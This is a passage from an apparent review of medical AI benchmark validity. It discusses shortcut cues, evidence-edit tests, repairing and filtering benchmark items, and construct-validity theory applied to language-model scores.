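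These percentages describe the dataset more than the models. If 82.8% of all combinations lack sufficient evidence, a similar share of correct predictions will lack it even when a model reads carefully. Xu and colleagues make this point and don't claim that the models ignored the interviews. But the result shows that the labels are a poor basis for measuring how well a model reads an interview, because they often depend on information the model never received.

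One prompt told the models to abstain when the interview did not contain enough evidence. Unsupported correct answers fell from about 48–49% of all predictions to 21–40%, but the models then answered as few as 34.5% of the questions. At least 69% of their remaining correct answers still lacked support. The prompt made the models more cautious, but they were still not good at recognising when they had enough evidence.

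Xu and colleagues also edited interviews to check the judges. Deleting the evidence should make it absent, adding a full denial of the symptom should make it support "no", adding a contradiction should make it conflicting, and adding a remark about someone else's symptoms should change nothing. Human annotators recovered the intended result for 80% to 92% of the edits, depending on the type. The summary figures for individual language-model judges were only 4% to 28%, though a more detailed table lists 33% for one judge on one type. Missing or invalid votes probably lowered these scores.

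This failure is serious because the same kind of judge produced the 82.8% figure. The main finding still held when checked against human labels. Two people labelled 120 combinations without seeing the models' judgements, and a third settled disagreements. The panel of models matched the human labels 76.5% of the time. Using the human labels lowered the average share of correct predictions without support only from 81.8% to 79.1%.

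### Reversing the diagnosis in a hospital note

Assigning diagnosis codes to hospital notes allows a direct test of whether a model follows a change in the evidence. The main experiment in *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) trained small "student" models to imitate a larger "teacher", Qwen3-14B. One method trained students to copy the teacher's written reasoning. A new method also trained them to direct their attention to the same parts of the text as the teacher. Saha Roy pre-registered a test of whether the new method made students more responsive to evidence, fixing the rules before drawing the cases.

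Each case began with a discharge summary that supported a diagnosis code A. The edited version supported a different code B, which coding rules generally don't allow alongside A. Two controls made an irrelevant edit of matching length and changed the order of the text. Each model coded every version four times. An answer scored +1 if it contained A but not B, −1 if it contained B but not A, and 0 otherwise. The measure of sensitivity was

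D = (average score on the original − average score on the edited note) / 2

A model that always answers A has a D of 0, and one that switches from A to B every time has a D of 1. But a model that correctly answers A at first and then gives neither code has a D of 0.5 without ever identifying the new diagnosis. The separate rates are therefore more informative:

| | Teacher | One student trained with the new method |
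|---|---|---|
| A only, original note | 68.9% | 56.1% |
| A only, irrelevant edit | 64.4% | 50.8% |
| A only, diagnosis reversed | about 11% | about 16% |
| B only, diagnosis reversed | 44.7% | 8.3% |
| D | 0.511 | 0.242 |

The student responded to the missing evidence for A, since the irrelevant edit had a much smaller effect, but it rarely switched to B. Across all the students, only about 8% to 17% of answers followed the reversed evidence. A test that counted only whether the original answer disappeared would have given the student almost as high a score as the teacher.

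The new training method had no detectable effect on D. The average increase was 0.019 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.061), well below the 0.10 that Saha Roy had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. With only 33 cases, a small improvement remains possible. The comparison between teacher and students somewhat favours the teacher, because the cases came from notes on which the teacher had already found the right code.

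### Answers with a single-word error

*MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) changes the answer instead of the evidence. GPT-4o rewrote answers to medical questions, then introduced one small factual error into a copy of each. In one of the 646 pairs, the error changes a statement about the risk of death in patients *with* head injuries to one about patients *without* them. The model being tested sees the question and one answer from a pair, and has to judge whether that answer is correct.

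A reader can rarely tell from general knowledge which version a particular study supports, and so needs the passage. A strong language model reached 91% macro F1 with the correct passage, while no system scored above about 60% without it. If random guessing scores 50%, that model could keep at most about a quarter of its above-chance performance without the passage. Models kept far more than that on BioASQ without its snippets.

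The items are difficult partly because of how they were selected. GPT-4o produced many candidate errors, and a filter kept only those that a language-model judge chose over the true answer. Kwok and colleagues report that the items remained hard for other models.

When the model received the wrong passage, its score fell to about 35%. Kwok and colleagues say the model relied on the passage and was misled. But it may instead have labelled both answers false, which would be sensible because an unrelated passage supports neither. Labelling every answer false scores 33.3% on this measure, close to the reported 35%. Adding a third option, "the passage doesn't say", would distinguish a model that detects the wrong passage from one that misreads it.

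### When a language model writes the edits

Writing these edits by hand takes time, so researchers often give the work to a language model. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses typical instructions, which require the model to change only the evidence that supports the current diagnosis, leave everything else exactly as it was and keep the length within 5% of the original. Following all of these rules is hard because a diagnosis often appears in several places in a patient's record. If the model changes a test result but leaves the matching drug on the medication list, the edited note contradicts itself.

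In Saha Roy's test, a generative AI system helped draft the reversed notes. Saha Roy reviewed 80 proposals, and only 33 passed. Of the rest, 40 had no coherent reversal, five had an unsuitable pair of codes, and two had a problem with the evidence. Without this review, the test could have marked a model wrong for giving a sensible answer to a muddled note.

Mo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to replace treatments throughout the MedEvidence trials. They checked 50 items of each kind to make sure it had replaced every mention, and a clinician checked whether the medical substitutes could plausibly treat the same condition. They also audited all the toxic items and removed three in which GPT-5-mini had refused to write the edit, but the garbled question about mustard gas remained.

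Three annotators with biomedical training reviewed 120 pairs from MedFabric without knowing which answer was false. After they settled disputed cases by checking the full source document, they confirmed 85.8% of the supposed errors. The rest were additions that the source did not support but that weren't necessarily false, so a model that accepts one loses a point even though it may have made no factual mistake.

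The safest check is to have people answer the edited item without telling them the intended answer, as in EviDial. If they can't reach that answer from the text, the item needs to be fixed. EviDial's results suggest that language models are not yet a good substitute for people in this check.

Finally, an edit can leave a trace in the writing style. In MedHallu, the source of MedFabric's questions, people wrote the true answers and a language model wrote the false ones. An online tool rated one false answer 72% likely to be machine-written and its true counterpart 3%. Simple classifiers using only surface features told true answers from false ones 80% to 88% of the time. For MedFabric, GPT-4o rewrote the true answers too, and the classifiers' accuracy was between 31% and 56%. Researchers who edit abstracts can take the same precaution by having the model reword the unedited versions too, without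 changing the reported results.

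## Rewriting or removing items that can be answered without the evidence

When a control shows that models can answer an item without its evidence, a benchmark's makers can repair the item or delete it. A *matched repair* is a minimal edit that removes a suspected cue but keeps the medical content and the correct answer. If accuracy falls after such a small change, the cue was probably helping models answer the item. Deletion takes less work, but it reveals less about why the models succeeded and can discard sound items.

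### Four levels of evidence for a shortcut

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tried both remedies on 7,706 multiple-choice questions with medical images, taken from six existing sets. They grade the evidence for a shortcut at four levels:

- A *screened candidate* is an item that a rule or a language model has flagged, for example because the correct option is the longest.
- An *ablation-supported* candidate is one that models still answer when part of the input, such as the image, is missing.
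- A *repair-supported* candidate is one where a matched repair changes the models' answers.
- An *expert-validated* candidate is one where medical experts agree that the repair weakens the cue and leaves the item medically valid.

Screening alone reveals little about how models answer. Of the 13,940 images in the audit, 4,970 carry arrows, boxes or other added marks. Wang and colleagues erased marks that pointed to the relevant finding in the images of 200 items. Accuracy fell by 3.55 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini but only 0.05 for GPT-5.4. Some models often mentioned the marks in their explanations but answered about as well without them.

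For the second level, they gave 13 configurations of open models different parts of each item:

| Input | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options (text only) | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Random guessing would score 22.13%, so the models kept 79% of their above-chance performance without the image and 19% with only the answer options. Some of that 79% reflects legitimate use of the patient's history. The scores listed for individual open models average only about 52% with all the inputs and 46% without the image, perhaps because the 13 configurations count some models twice, with and without extended reasoning. Those averages also give a retained share of about 80% without the image.

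### Three repairs to the answer options

An item that models can answer from its text may contain several cues. To test the cues separately, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 edit the options, then ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each original and repaired item.

When the correct option was the longest, GPT-5.4 lengthened one or two wrong options, for instance by spelling out an abbreviation, until at least one was five characters longer than the correct one. When a wrong option contained an absolute word such as "only" or "never", which makes a claim easy to reject, GPT-5.4 substituted less conspicuous wording that kept the option wrong. The third repair was for items where only the correct option had a phrase about location, direction or a similar relation.

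| Cue | Pairs | Change in accuracy | Choice of the edited wrong option | Choice of other wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 306 | −6.58 | +9.47 | −2.87 |
| Absolute wording | 101 | −3.50 | +4.07 | −1.46 |
| Spatial wording | 101 | −4.77 | +2.63 (46 pairs) | −0.69 (46 pairs) |

All figures are in percentage points. The last two columns show that the models shifted their answers towards the option that GPT-5.4 had edited. This helps to rule out the possibility that the edits simply made the items harder or more confusing, which should have spread the new errors over all the wrong options.

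A longer option may also be more plausible, so the length result was checked by having another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shorten the correct option and leave the wrong ones unchanged. When models received only the options, they then chose the correct one 6.79 points less often. In the 71 pairs where the correct option stopped being the longest, they chose the longest wrong option 4.82 points more often. But the correct option was still the longest in most of the 306 pairs, so the models were probably responding to lost detail as well as to length.

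The spatial repair is harder to interpret because, in 55 of its 101 pairs, it changed something else as well as a wrong option. In the other 46, the shift towards the edited option was small, so rewording elsewhere in the item may account for part of the 4.77-point drop.

These drops apply only to items with the cue. The correct option is the single longest in 21.6% of the questions. If repairing all of those questions lowered accuracy on them by 6.58 points, accuracy on the whole collection would fall by about 1.4 points. So although length is a shortcut, it accounts for little of the 54% that models score without images.

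GPT-5.4 lost only 1.8, 1.4 and 0.5 points on the items repaired for length, absolute and spatial cues, and none of these losses is clearly different from zero. It may depend less on these cues because it has more medical knowledge. It also wrote the edits, which could have made the repaired items easier for it.

Medical experts reviewed 150 of the repairs, 50 of each kind. They rated 142 valid, had minor concerns about eight and rejected none. They judged that 91 repairs had reduced the cue and another 57 had partly reduced it. The validity ratings support the medical content of the edits, but a medically valid edit can still make an item harder.

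Yes-or-no items have no answer options to lengthen, so repairing them means changing the question or the evidence. Possible changes to the questions include rewriting EHRSQL's topic-like unanswerable questions as full sentences and deleting "significantly" from PubMedQA's liver-graft question. Rewording does not stop a model from answering from prior knowledge. Preventing that requires reversing the result reported in the abstract.

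### Replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the edited versions, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%.

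Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning has not changed. This is doubtful, because a model can answer the original by finding the best option, but in the edited version it has to reject all the other options before choosing "none of the above". Exam questions often ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "best" next step, and a second-best option can look acceptable once the best is removed. Models may also have learned that "none of the above" is seldom correct.

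The edit therefore isn't a matched repair, since it removes the correct answer along with any cue to it. A control could have replaced a wrong option with the same phrase, which would show how much the phrase itself disturbs the models. Testing doctors on both versions would also have helped. The drops are large enough to be worrying, but they measure the difficulty of a changed task as well as any reliance on familiar patterns. (The printed confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from 74 questions and not 68.)

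### Seven versions of the same question

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar replacement as one of seven versions of each question. The other six are the original, a version with the correct option always in position D, one without option letters, one with Roman numerals, one that asks for the three incorrect options, and an open question with no options. The roughly 3,150 questions come from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general exam benchmark.

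ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions, and ReCon is the share for which it gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. GPT-5-mini, the best of 11 models, averaged 84.4% accuracy across the versions, but its ReAcc was 58.0% and its ReCon 62.8%. Extra training on medical text did not generally improve either score.

ReAcc has to be lower than average accuracy, because it can't exceed the score on the hardest version. For most models the hardest version was the one with "None of the provided options", which has the same problems as the edit by Bedi and colleagues. If GPT-5-mini's errors had been independent across the versions, its ReAcc would have been about 31% (0.844 to the seventh power). The actual 58.0% means that its errors clustered on the same questions, as they would if it knew some facts and lacked others.

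The open version is a good test for cues in the options because it has no options. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that removing the options lowered accuracy by 31.3 points on average across their twelve models. Part of that drop is unrelated to cues, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it. They also found that options make small models look closer to large ones than they are, whereas Cocchieri and colleagues found that small models often did better on the open questions than on the altered multiple-choice ones. Cocchieri and colleagues had excluded questions that make no sense without their options, which may partly explain why the findings differ.

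They left out PubMedQA because they considered yes-or-no questions unsuitable for conversion to an open format. The questions could still be converted by asking what a trial found and having a grader check the reply against the abstract's figures, though the result would no longer be a yes-or-no test.

### Repairs that create new faults

A rewrite must add no faults of its own for a fall in accuracy to prove that a cue mattered. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) built *BenchMarker*, a toolkit that uses language models to check whether a multiple-choice item appears online, whether its options give away the answer, and whether it breaks any of 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. They ran it on twelve general benchmarks, not specifically medical ones.

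One test compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a revision in which language models wrote additional wrong options to make the test harder. Mean accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. But the share of items with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share in which a supposedly wrong option was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an atomic number changes. The answer is "zero", but one of the added options is "does not change", so a model can lose points for a correct answer.

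Balepur and colleagues also asked three models to fix the writing faults in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The share of items that broke at least two writing rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new fault. When a language model repairs medical items, every item that the benchmark publishes, not just a sample, needs the kind of expert check that Wang and colleagues carried out.

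*BenchMarker* also defines a shortcut more narrowly than most studies do. Three models answer from the options alone and guess what the question was. If the guessed question matches the real one, the toolkit does not count the success as a shortcut, since the model has in effect answered the question. This cut the share of flagged items in TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. The rule suits tests of knowledge but not tests of reading, because a model that guesses the question correctly has still answered without the passage.

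### Deleting every item that any model can guess

Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept much of their accuracy without images, and they propose a method called *B-Clean* to remove the items responsible. Every model being compared first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete each item that at least one model got right and score all the models, with images, on the remaining items. They also describe an optional step, which they did not use, in which researchers train a text-only model to find more items to delete.

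They applied B-Clean to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. The last three columns give accuracy with images before and after deletion.

| Benchmark | Items kept | Removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 75.3% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 74.3% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
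| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 77.0% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

After cleaning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro changed places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, while Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues take the changes as a sign that guessing had inflated the original rankings. This evidence is weak, because the two models were only about five items apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and ten apart on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, well within the range of chance. It is more interesting that GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro.

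After cleaning, all three models scored close to chance on MicroVQA even with the images, where guessing among five options scores 20%. These scores are weak evidence that the models can't read microscope images, because the cleaning removed most of the questions Gemini-3-Pro had answered correctly with them. It originally answered about 717 questions correctly with images, and only 56 of those remained. It had answered about 661 of the deleted questions correctly with images, but only 335 without them. So at least 326 of the deleted questions were ones that Gemini-3-Pro got right with the image and wrong without it, the kind that best shows a model using the image. B-Clean deleted them because another model had answered them without the image.

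Much of this deletion may be due to luck. B-Clean removed 77% of the items in MicroVQA, close to the 79% it would have removed if the three models' correct answers without the image had been unrelated to one another. If all three models had used the same strong cue, they would have answered the same items correctly, and the share removed would have been closer to 45%, the best model's score without images. The models' correct answers overlapped more on the other two benchmarks.

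### Why yes-or-no items suffer most

Luck does far more damage when there are only two answers. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 sound yes-or-no items, with no cue in any of them, and three models guess independently without the images. The first is right on about 500, which the researchers delete. The second is right on 250 of the remaining 500, and the third on 125 of the remaining 250. That leaves 125 items, so the method has thrown out 87.5% of a faultless benchmark:

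1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

With five options, three guessers would remove 48.8%. Each additional model removes more, and ten guessers would leave about one yes-or-no item in 1,000.

Many real models lean towards yes instead of guessing independently, so deleting the items they answer correctly can also leave a benchmark with mostly no items. In the invented benchmark from earlier, a model given only the questions answered 624 of 650 yes items and 161 of 350 no items correctly. Deleting the items it answered correctly leaves 26 yes items and 189 no items, and a program that always answers no would then score 88%.

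Deleting items also breaks paired benchmarks, in which each question appears once with evidence for yes and once with evidence for no. A model that sees only the question and gives the same answer both times is right on exactly one item of each pair. If that item is removed, the correct answer to the remaining one is always the opposite of the model's answer. Another model that gives the opposite answer to each question could then score 100% without any evidence.

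Several filters try to separate luck from real success:

- *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one that deletes an item only if a model answers it correctly without the video three times, with the options in a different order each time.
- The filter in *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, deletes only the items that all five models answer without the image. This removed 497 questions and left the models' ranking unchanged.
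- *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses a cutoff of two thirds for the average image-free score of a group of models.
- The procedure in *Seeing is Believing* (2026) looks at the model's probabilities and treats a correct answer as luck if no option reached 65%.

Removing an item only when every run or every model answers it correctly without the evidence would spare many sound yes-or-no items. Five independent guessers would all be right on only 3% of them. But repeated runs help little if a model always gives the same default answer, and requiring every model to succeed keeps items that one model can answer from a cue the others missed.

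### What would an unseen model score?

Wang and colleagues built MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 items from three of their six sources, by repairing some candidate items and deleting others. They kept 22.6% of the candidates. They had to delete items they could not repair. In 65 cases, text printed in the image revealed or nearly revealed the answer, and they could safely edit only 15 of those. In nine others, an implant, tube or similar object gave away the answer, and erasing it would have falsified the image.

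On the finished set, accuracy was 5.21% with text only and 12.33% with options only. These scores are too low to show that the shortcuts are gone. Every source has a guessing rate of at least 20%, so picking answers at random would score about four times the text-only result. A score that far below chance suggests that the researchers selected items on which models of this kind had already failed. Wang and colleagues say the selection included "difficulty and visual-dependence scoring" but don't name the models used for scoring.

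*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* reports the same effect. The model that filtered a video benchmark scored 19.3% on the remaining items without the video, below the 25.7% expected by chance, and the paper attributes this to how the filter was built. A fairer test would use models that took no part in the selection. Wang and colleagues compare many models on MedQA-MM with full input, but they don't identify any text-only score as coming from a model that wasn't used to select the items.

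The best evidence on models not used to filter the items comes from law. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the options without the question, in eight random orders. Ovcharov deleted the items that Haiku got right at least five times. Random guessing would reach that threshold on only 2.7% of four-option items, but on 36% of yes-or-no items. Luck does not explain Haiku's success, because it was right all eight times on 1,419 items, where chance predicts fewer than one.

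On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. After correcting for each model's preference for certain answer positions, Ovcharov found that four of 18 models not used in the filtering still did clearly better than chance, while the others scored close to chance. The filter had removed items whose answers Haiku could recognise without the question, but stronger models could still recognise some of the remaining answers.

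The same is probably true of medical items, since a model that knows more medicine can rule out more wrong options. An unseen model could therefore score well above 5.21% on MedQA-MM from the text alone, and a strong one could score above chance. Ovcharov also tried rewriting the wrong options, which lowered the score to 16.8%. This is no better than the 25% expected by chance, because a score below chance also carries information about the answer. For example, if a model gets every question wrong on a yes-or-no test, reversing its answers makes them all correct.

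### What the remaining items have in common

Filtering can lower models' scores and change their ranking. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four general-language datasets with AFLite, the algorithm behind MedNLI's difficult subset, using 18 different models in turn. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. With scores so close together, the ranking depended heavily on which model had done the filtering, and models built on the same base as the filtering model did especially badly.

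Phang and colleagues also found that the filtered sets contained an unusually large share of items on which human annotators had disagreed. This is expected, because a capable model's answer will often not match a wrong label, and the filter keeps items that models get wrong. MedQA-MM may have the same problem. Accuracy with the full input was only 26.59%, not far above guessing, and models did slightly better (28.47%) when they received the image and options without the question. When medical experts classified 70 errors by their main cause, they attributed 29, the largest group, to problems with the item or its data. Wang and colleagues caution that these proportions describe only the sample, but a benchmark with many such items would mark correct answers as wrong.

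Removing items can also change the mix of topics. Ovcharov's filter kept 74.3% of the questions on administrative law but only 61.4% of those on general legal knowledge. In a medical benchmark, filtering is most likely to remove items with a typical presentation or an expected result, since these are the easiest to guess. In PubMedQA, it would remove most trials in which an established drug worked as usual and keep those in which it failed. The remaining items would be useful for finding models that ignore the abstract. However, a program that always predicted the drug would fail would also score well on them, and a model's accuracy on them would not show how often it is right about a typical sample of studies.

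## Expert review, human comparison and validity theory

Repairing or deleting items rules out particular wrong explanations of a score, but a benchmark with no detectable shortcut could still measure something other than reading clinical evidence. Psychologists have long had the same problem measuring traits that nobody can observe directly, and some researchers now apply methods from psychology to medical benchmarks.

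### From a score to a construct

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argue that a test needs construct validation when no outside measure or agreed list of content fully defines the quality of interest. In their example, a test's scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. As a prediction of sweating, this result needs no interpretation. But anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety must address rival explanations, such as academic ambition. The claim would be better supported if scores also matched friends' ratings of how tense the students are and were unrelated to social class and career aims, which ambition should affect. Even then, a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be" correct.

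One of their cases, a test called Interpretation of Data, closely resembles a yes-or-no benchmark. It was meant to measure reasoning, but its scores also depended heavily on a student's tendency to answer "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the item was about.

They also say that if coaching raises test scores without improving schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. The text-only model that outscored radiologists on ReXVQA is an extreme case, since 100,000 practice questions raised its score but it still could not process an X-ray.

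Cronbach and Meehl want researchers to estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid or invalid. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share due to creativity is 36%, and the share would lie between 36% and 84%.

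This calculation is harder to apply to language models because strong models tend to do better at almost everything. A test of reading trials and a test of medical facts could correlate highly across models even if they measured different abilities. Running one model with and without the abstract avoids this problem because its general ability is the same in both runs.

### Messick's six aspects of validity

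Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. PubMedQA scores could therefore be a reasonable measure of how well a model predicts trial results but a poor measure of how well it reads them.

Messick names two main threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may depend on things outside it. The second threat can make a test too hard or too easy. "Construct-irrelevant easiness" arises when clues in an item give away the answer, or when some readers already know a comprehension passage well. In medical benchmarks, wording cues correspond to the clues, and memorised items to the familiar passages.

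Messick divides the evidence for validity into six aspects, each of which suggests a question about a yes-or-no clinical benchmark:

| Aspect | Question for the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the range of studies that doctors read, including trials with unexpected results? |
| Substantive (response process) | Does the model find the result that settles the question and base its answer on it? |
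| Structural (internal structure) | Does the scoring fit the skill, for instance by giving credit for a pair of opposite items only if both answers are right? |
| Generalizability | Does the score hold up with new abstracts, different wording and repeated runs? |
| External (relation to other measures) | Does the score agree more closely with other tests of reading trials than with tests of medical knowledge? |
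| Consequential | What happens to patients if a hospital relies on the score, and would a flaw in the benchmark be to blame for any harm? |

Evidence swaps and edited abstracts mainly address the second question. Messick does not require any particular form of evidence, as long as the remaining evidence is convincing. But a developer who claims that a model reasons from the abstract is making a claim about the response process, and other evidence probably cannot replace a direct test of that process.

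What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick's example is the ability to communicate mathematical ideas, which may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that some schools want to teach. Similarly, knowing that statins have a good reputation is irrelevant to reporting one trial's result, but relevant to advising a patient. Developers therefore need to define the construct before they can decide what counts as a shortcut.

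### Kane's chain of claims

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned validation into a procedure in which researchers state every claim that connects a score to its intended use, then test those claims, paying most attention to the weakest. In one of Kane's examples, which Messick discusses, using a test to place students in either remedial algebra or calculus depends on seven assumptions.

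Kane's approach has four main steps. For a model that scores 80% on PubMedQA, they would be:

- *Scoring:* the grading program recorded the answers correctly, and the labels are right.
- *Generalization:* the model would score about 80% on other questions of the same kind.
- *Extrapolation:* the score reflects how well the model reads new studies outside the benchmark.
- *Decision:* that performance is good enough for, say, a tool that summarises studies for doctors.

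A model that answers from the reputation of treatments could easily pass the first two steps. If the benchmark's makers added another thousand questions by the same method, the model would probably score 80% again. The argument fails at the third step, when the model is given a trial that contradicts the treatment's reputation. A larger benchmark would have narrower confidence intervals but would not reveal this problem.

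### How often benchmarks come with evidence

Most developers provide only part of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* reports a search of 46,114 articles from six machine-learning and language-technology conferences, after which 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so about 37% of all the benchmarks had a contested definition.

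Of the articles, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. To put their results in context, 35.2% compared them with a similar benchmark, 32.4% with a human baseline and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes articles that used real-world tasks, or whose authors suggested that their design better captured what users want. Neither feature would reveal a shortcut. The percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out specialist medical journals.

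Its checklist includes useful advice on measuring only the intended ability, but it has no step for testing models without the evidence. If a benchmark requires background knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, the reviewers recommend testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. This avoids penalising models for lacking a fact, but it does not address models that rely on background knowledge instead of reading the evidence. The checklist also recommends analysing errors, but shortcuts mostly produce correct answers, so developers need to examine correct answers too.

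### Checking a medical benchmark against hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues show how to test whether a benchmark score predicts performance on real cases. They used MedQA, the set of US medical licensing questions. For each question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found 10 doctors' notes from a large academic hospital in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the treatment plan. They then tested seven models on the questions and the matching cases:

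| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases whose MedQA question the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

If MedQA predicted performance perfectly, every figure in the last column would be close to 100%. Llama 3 was the best model on the hospital cases but ranked sixth of seven on MedQA. The correlation between the two scores is close to zero, although seven models are too few for a reliable estimate. Alaa and colleagues describe GPT-4 as the top model on MedQA, but PMY MedLlama scores higher in their table.

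They also conclude that a correct MedQA answer does little to predict success on the matching cases, which is true of GPT-4 but less so of most of the other models. For Orpomed, the figures imply an accuracy of about 38% on cases whose MedQA question it answered correctly and about 11% on the rest. MedQA results therefore seem to indicate, to some extent, which topics a model can handle, even though they rank the models badly.

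The drop from MedQA to hospital cases has several possible causes. The hospital cases had no answer options, and the notes contained many more medical details, some of them irrelevant. GPT-4 often gave no answer. The matching was also rough, because two patients who need the same drug may have little else in common. The experiment is evidence against treating MedQA scores as a measure of clinical skill, but it can't show how much of the score came from shortcuts.

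Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only the results, which would keep patient data private. Researchers could then rank benchmarks by how well hospitals had validated them, much as leaderboards rank models.

### Four Spanish health examinations

Researchers have decades of evidence about what people's exam scores mean. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, asked whether language models' scores can be interpreted the same way. They used 839 four-option questions from the January 2026 exams that select candidates for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy.

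The study tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus (all version 4.5) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of these six answered the questions once with a neutral prompt and once with an expert prompt, giving 12 configurations. The best scored 94.8%, and all 12 were right on 668 of the 828 questions with complete data. The average candidate scored 65.3% in medicine, 61.3% in pharmacy and 55.9% in nursing, with blank answers counted as wrong.

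García-Hidalgo and colleagues then compared which questions were difficult for people and for models. For each question, they calculated the share of candidates and the share of configurations that answered correctly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45), where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relation. On 147 questions, all 12 configurations answered correctly but fewer than half of the candidates did.

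Part of this mismatch is unavoidable, because the models answered so many questions correctly that their results could barely rank the questions by difficulty. To allow for this, the researchers simulated models whose only difference from human candidates was being better by the same amount on every question. The simulation produced a correlation of 0.63 and about 51 questions that people found hard but the models always answered correctly. The real models therefore differed from people in more than overall ability, at least as this simulation represents ability.

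This difference isn't evidence of shortcuts. A model trained on vast numbers of textbooks and articles should have its greatest advantage on obscure facts, which are hard for candidates because few have learned them. But the result does mean that evidence about what the exam measures in people doesn't automatically apply to models.

When the models answered incorrectly, they chose the candidates' most popular wrong option 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected from how plausible candidates found each wrong option. This does not show whether models share human misconceptions.

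#### Surface features and missing images

The researchers also trained a classifier on 11 surface features of the answer options, including length, position, negation and words such as "always". They trained it on three exams and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each exam. It chose the right answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 34.6% for always choosing the longest option and 25% for guessing. Length was therefore the only cue that helped much, and it could account for only about 14% of the best model's above-chance performance.

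The models scored slightly higher on questions the classifier got right (93.2%) than on the others (91.7%), but those questions were also easier for people. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no clear sign that the models relied on the same cues. Such reliance would be hard to detect with scores so close to 100%, and the classifier could also have missed subtler cues. Giving the models only the answer options from the Spanish questions would have been a stronger test. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified many correct answers this way on the Ukrainian exam for judges.

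Some questions came with images. In medicine, the models received the images and scored 89.9% on those questions, compared with 96.6% on the rest. In nursing and pharmacy they received only the text, and scored 71.2% and 95.1% respectively. The two groups come from different exams, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the missing images alone.

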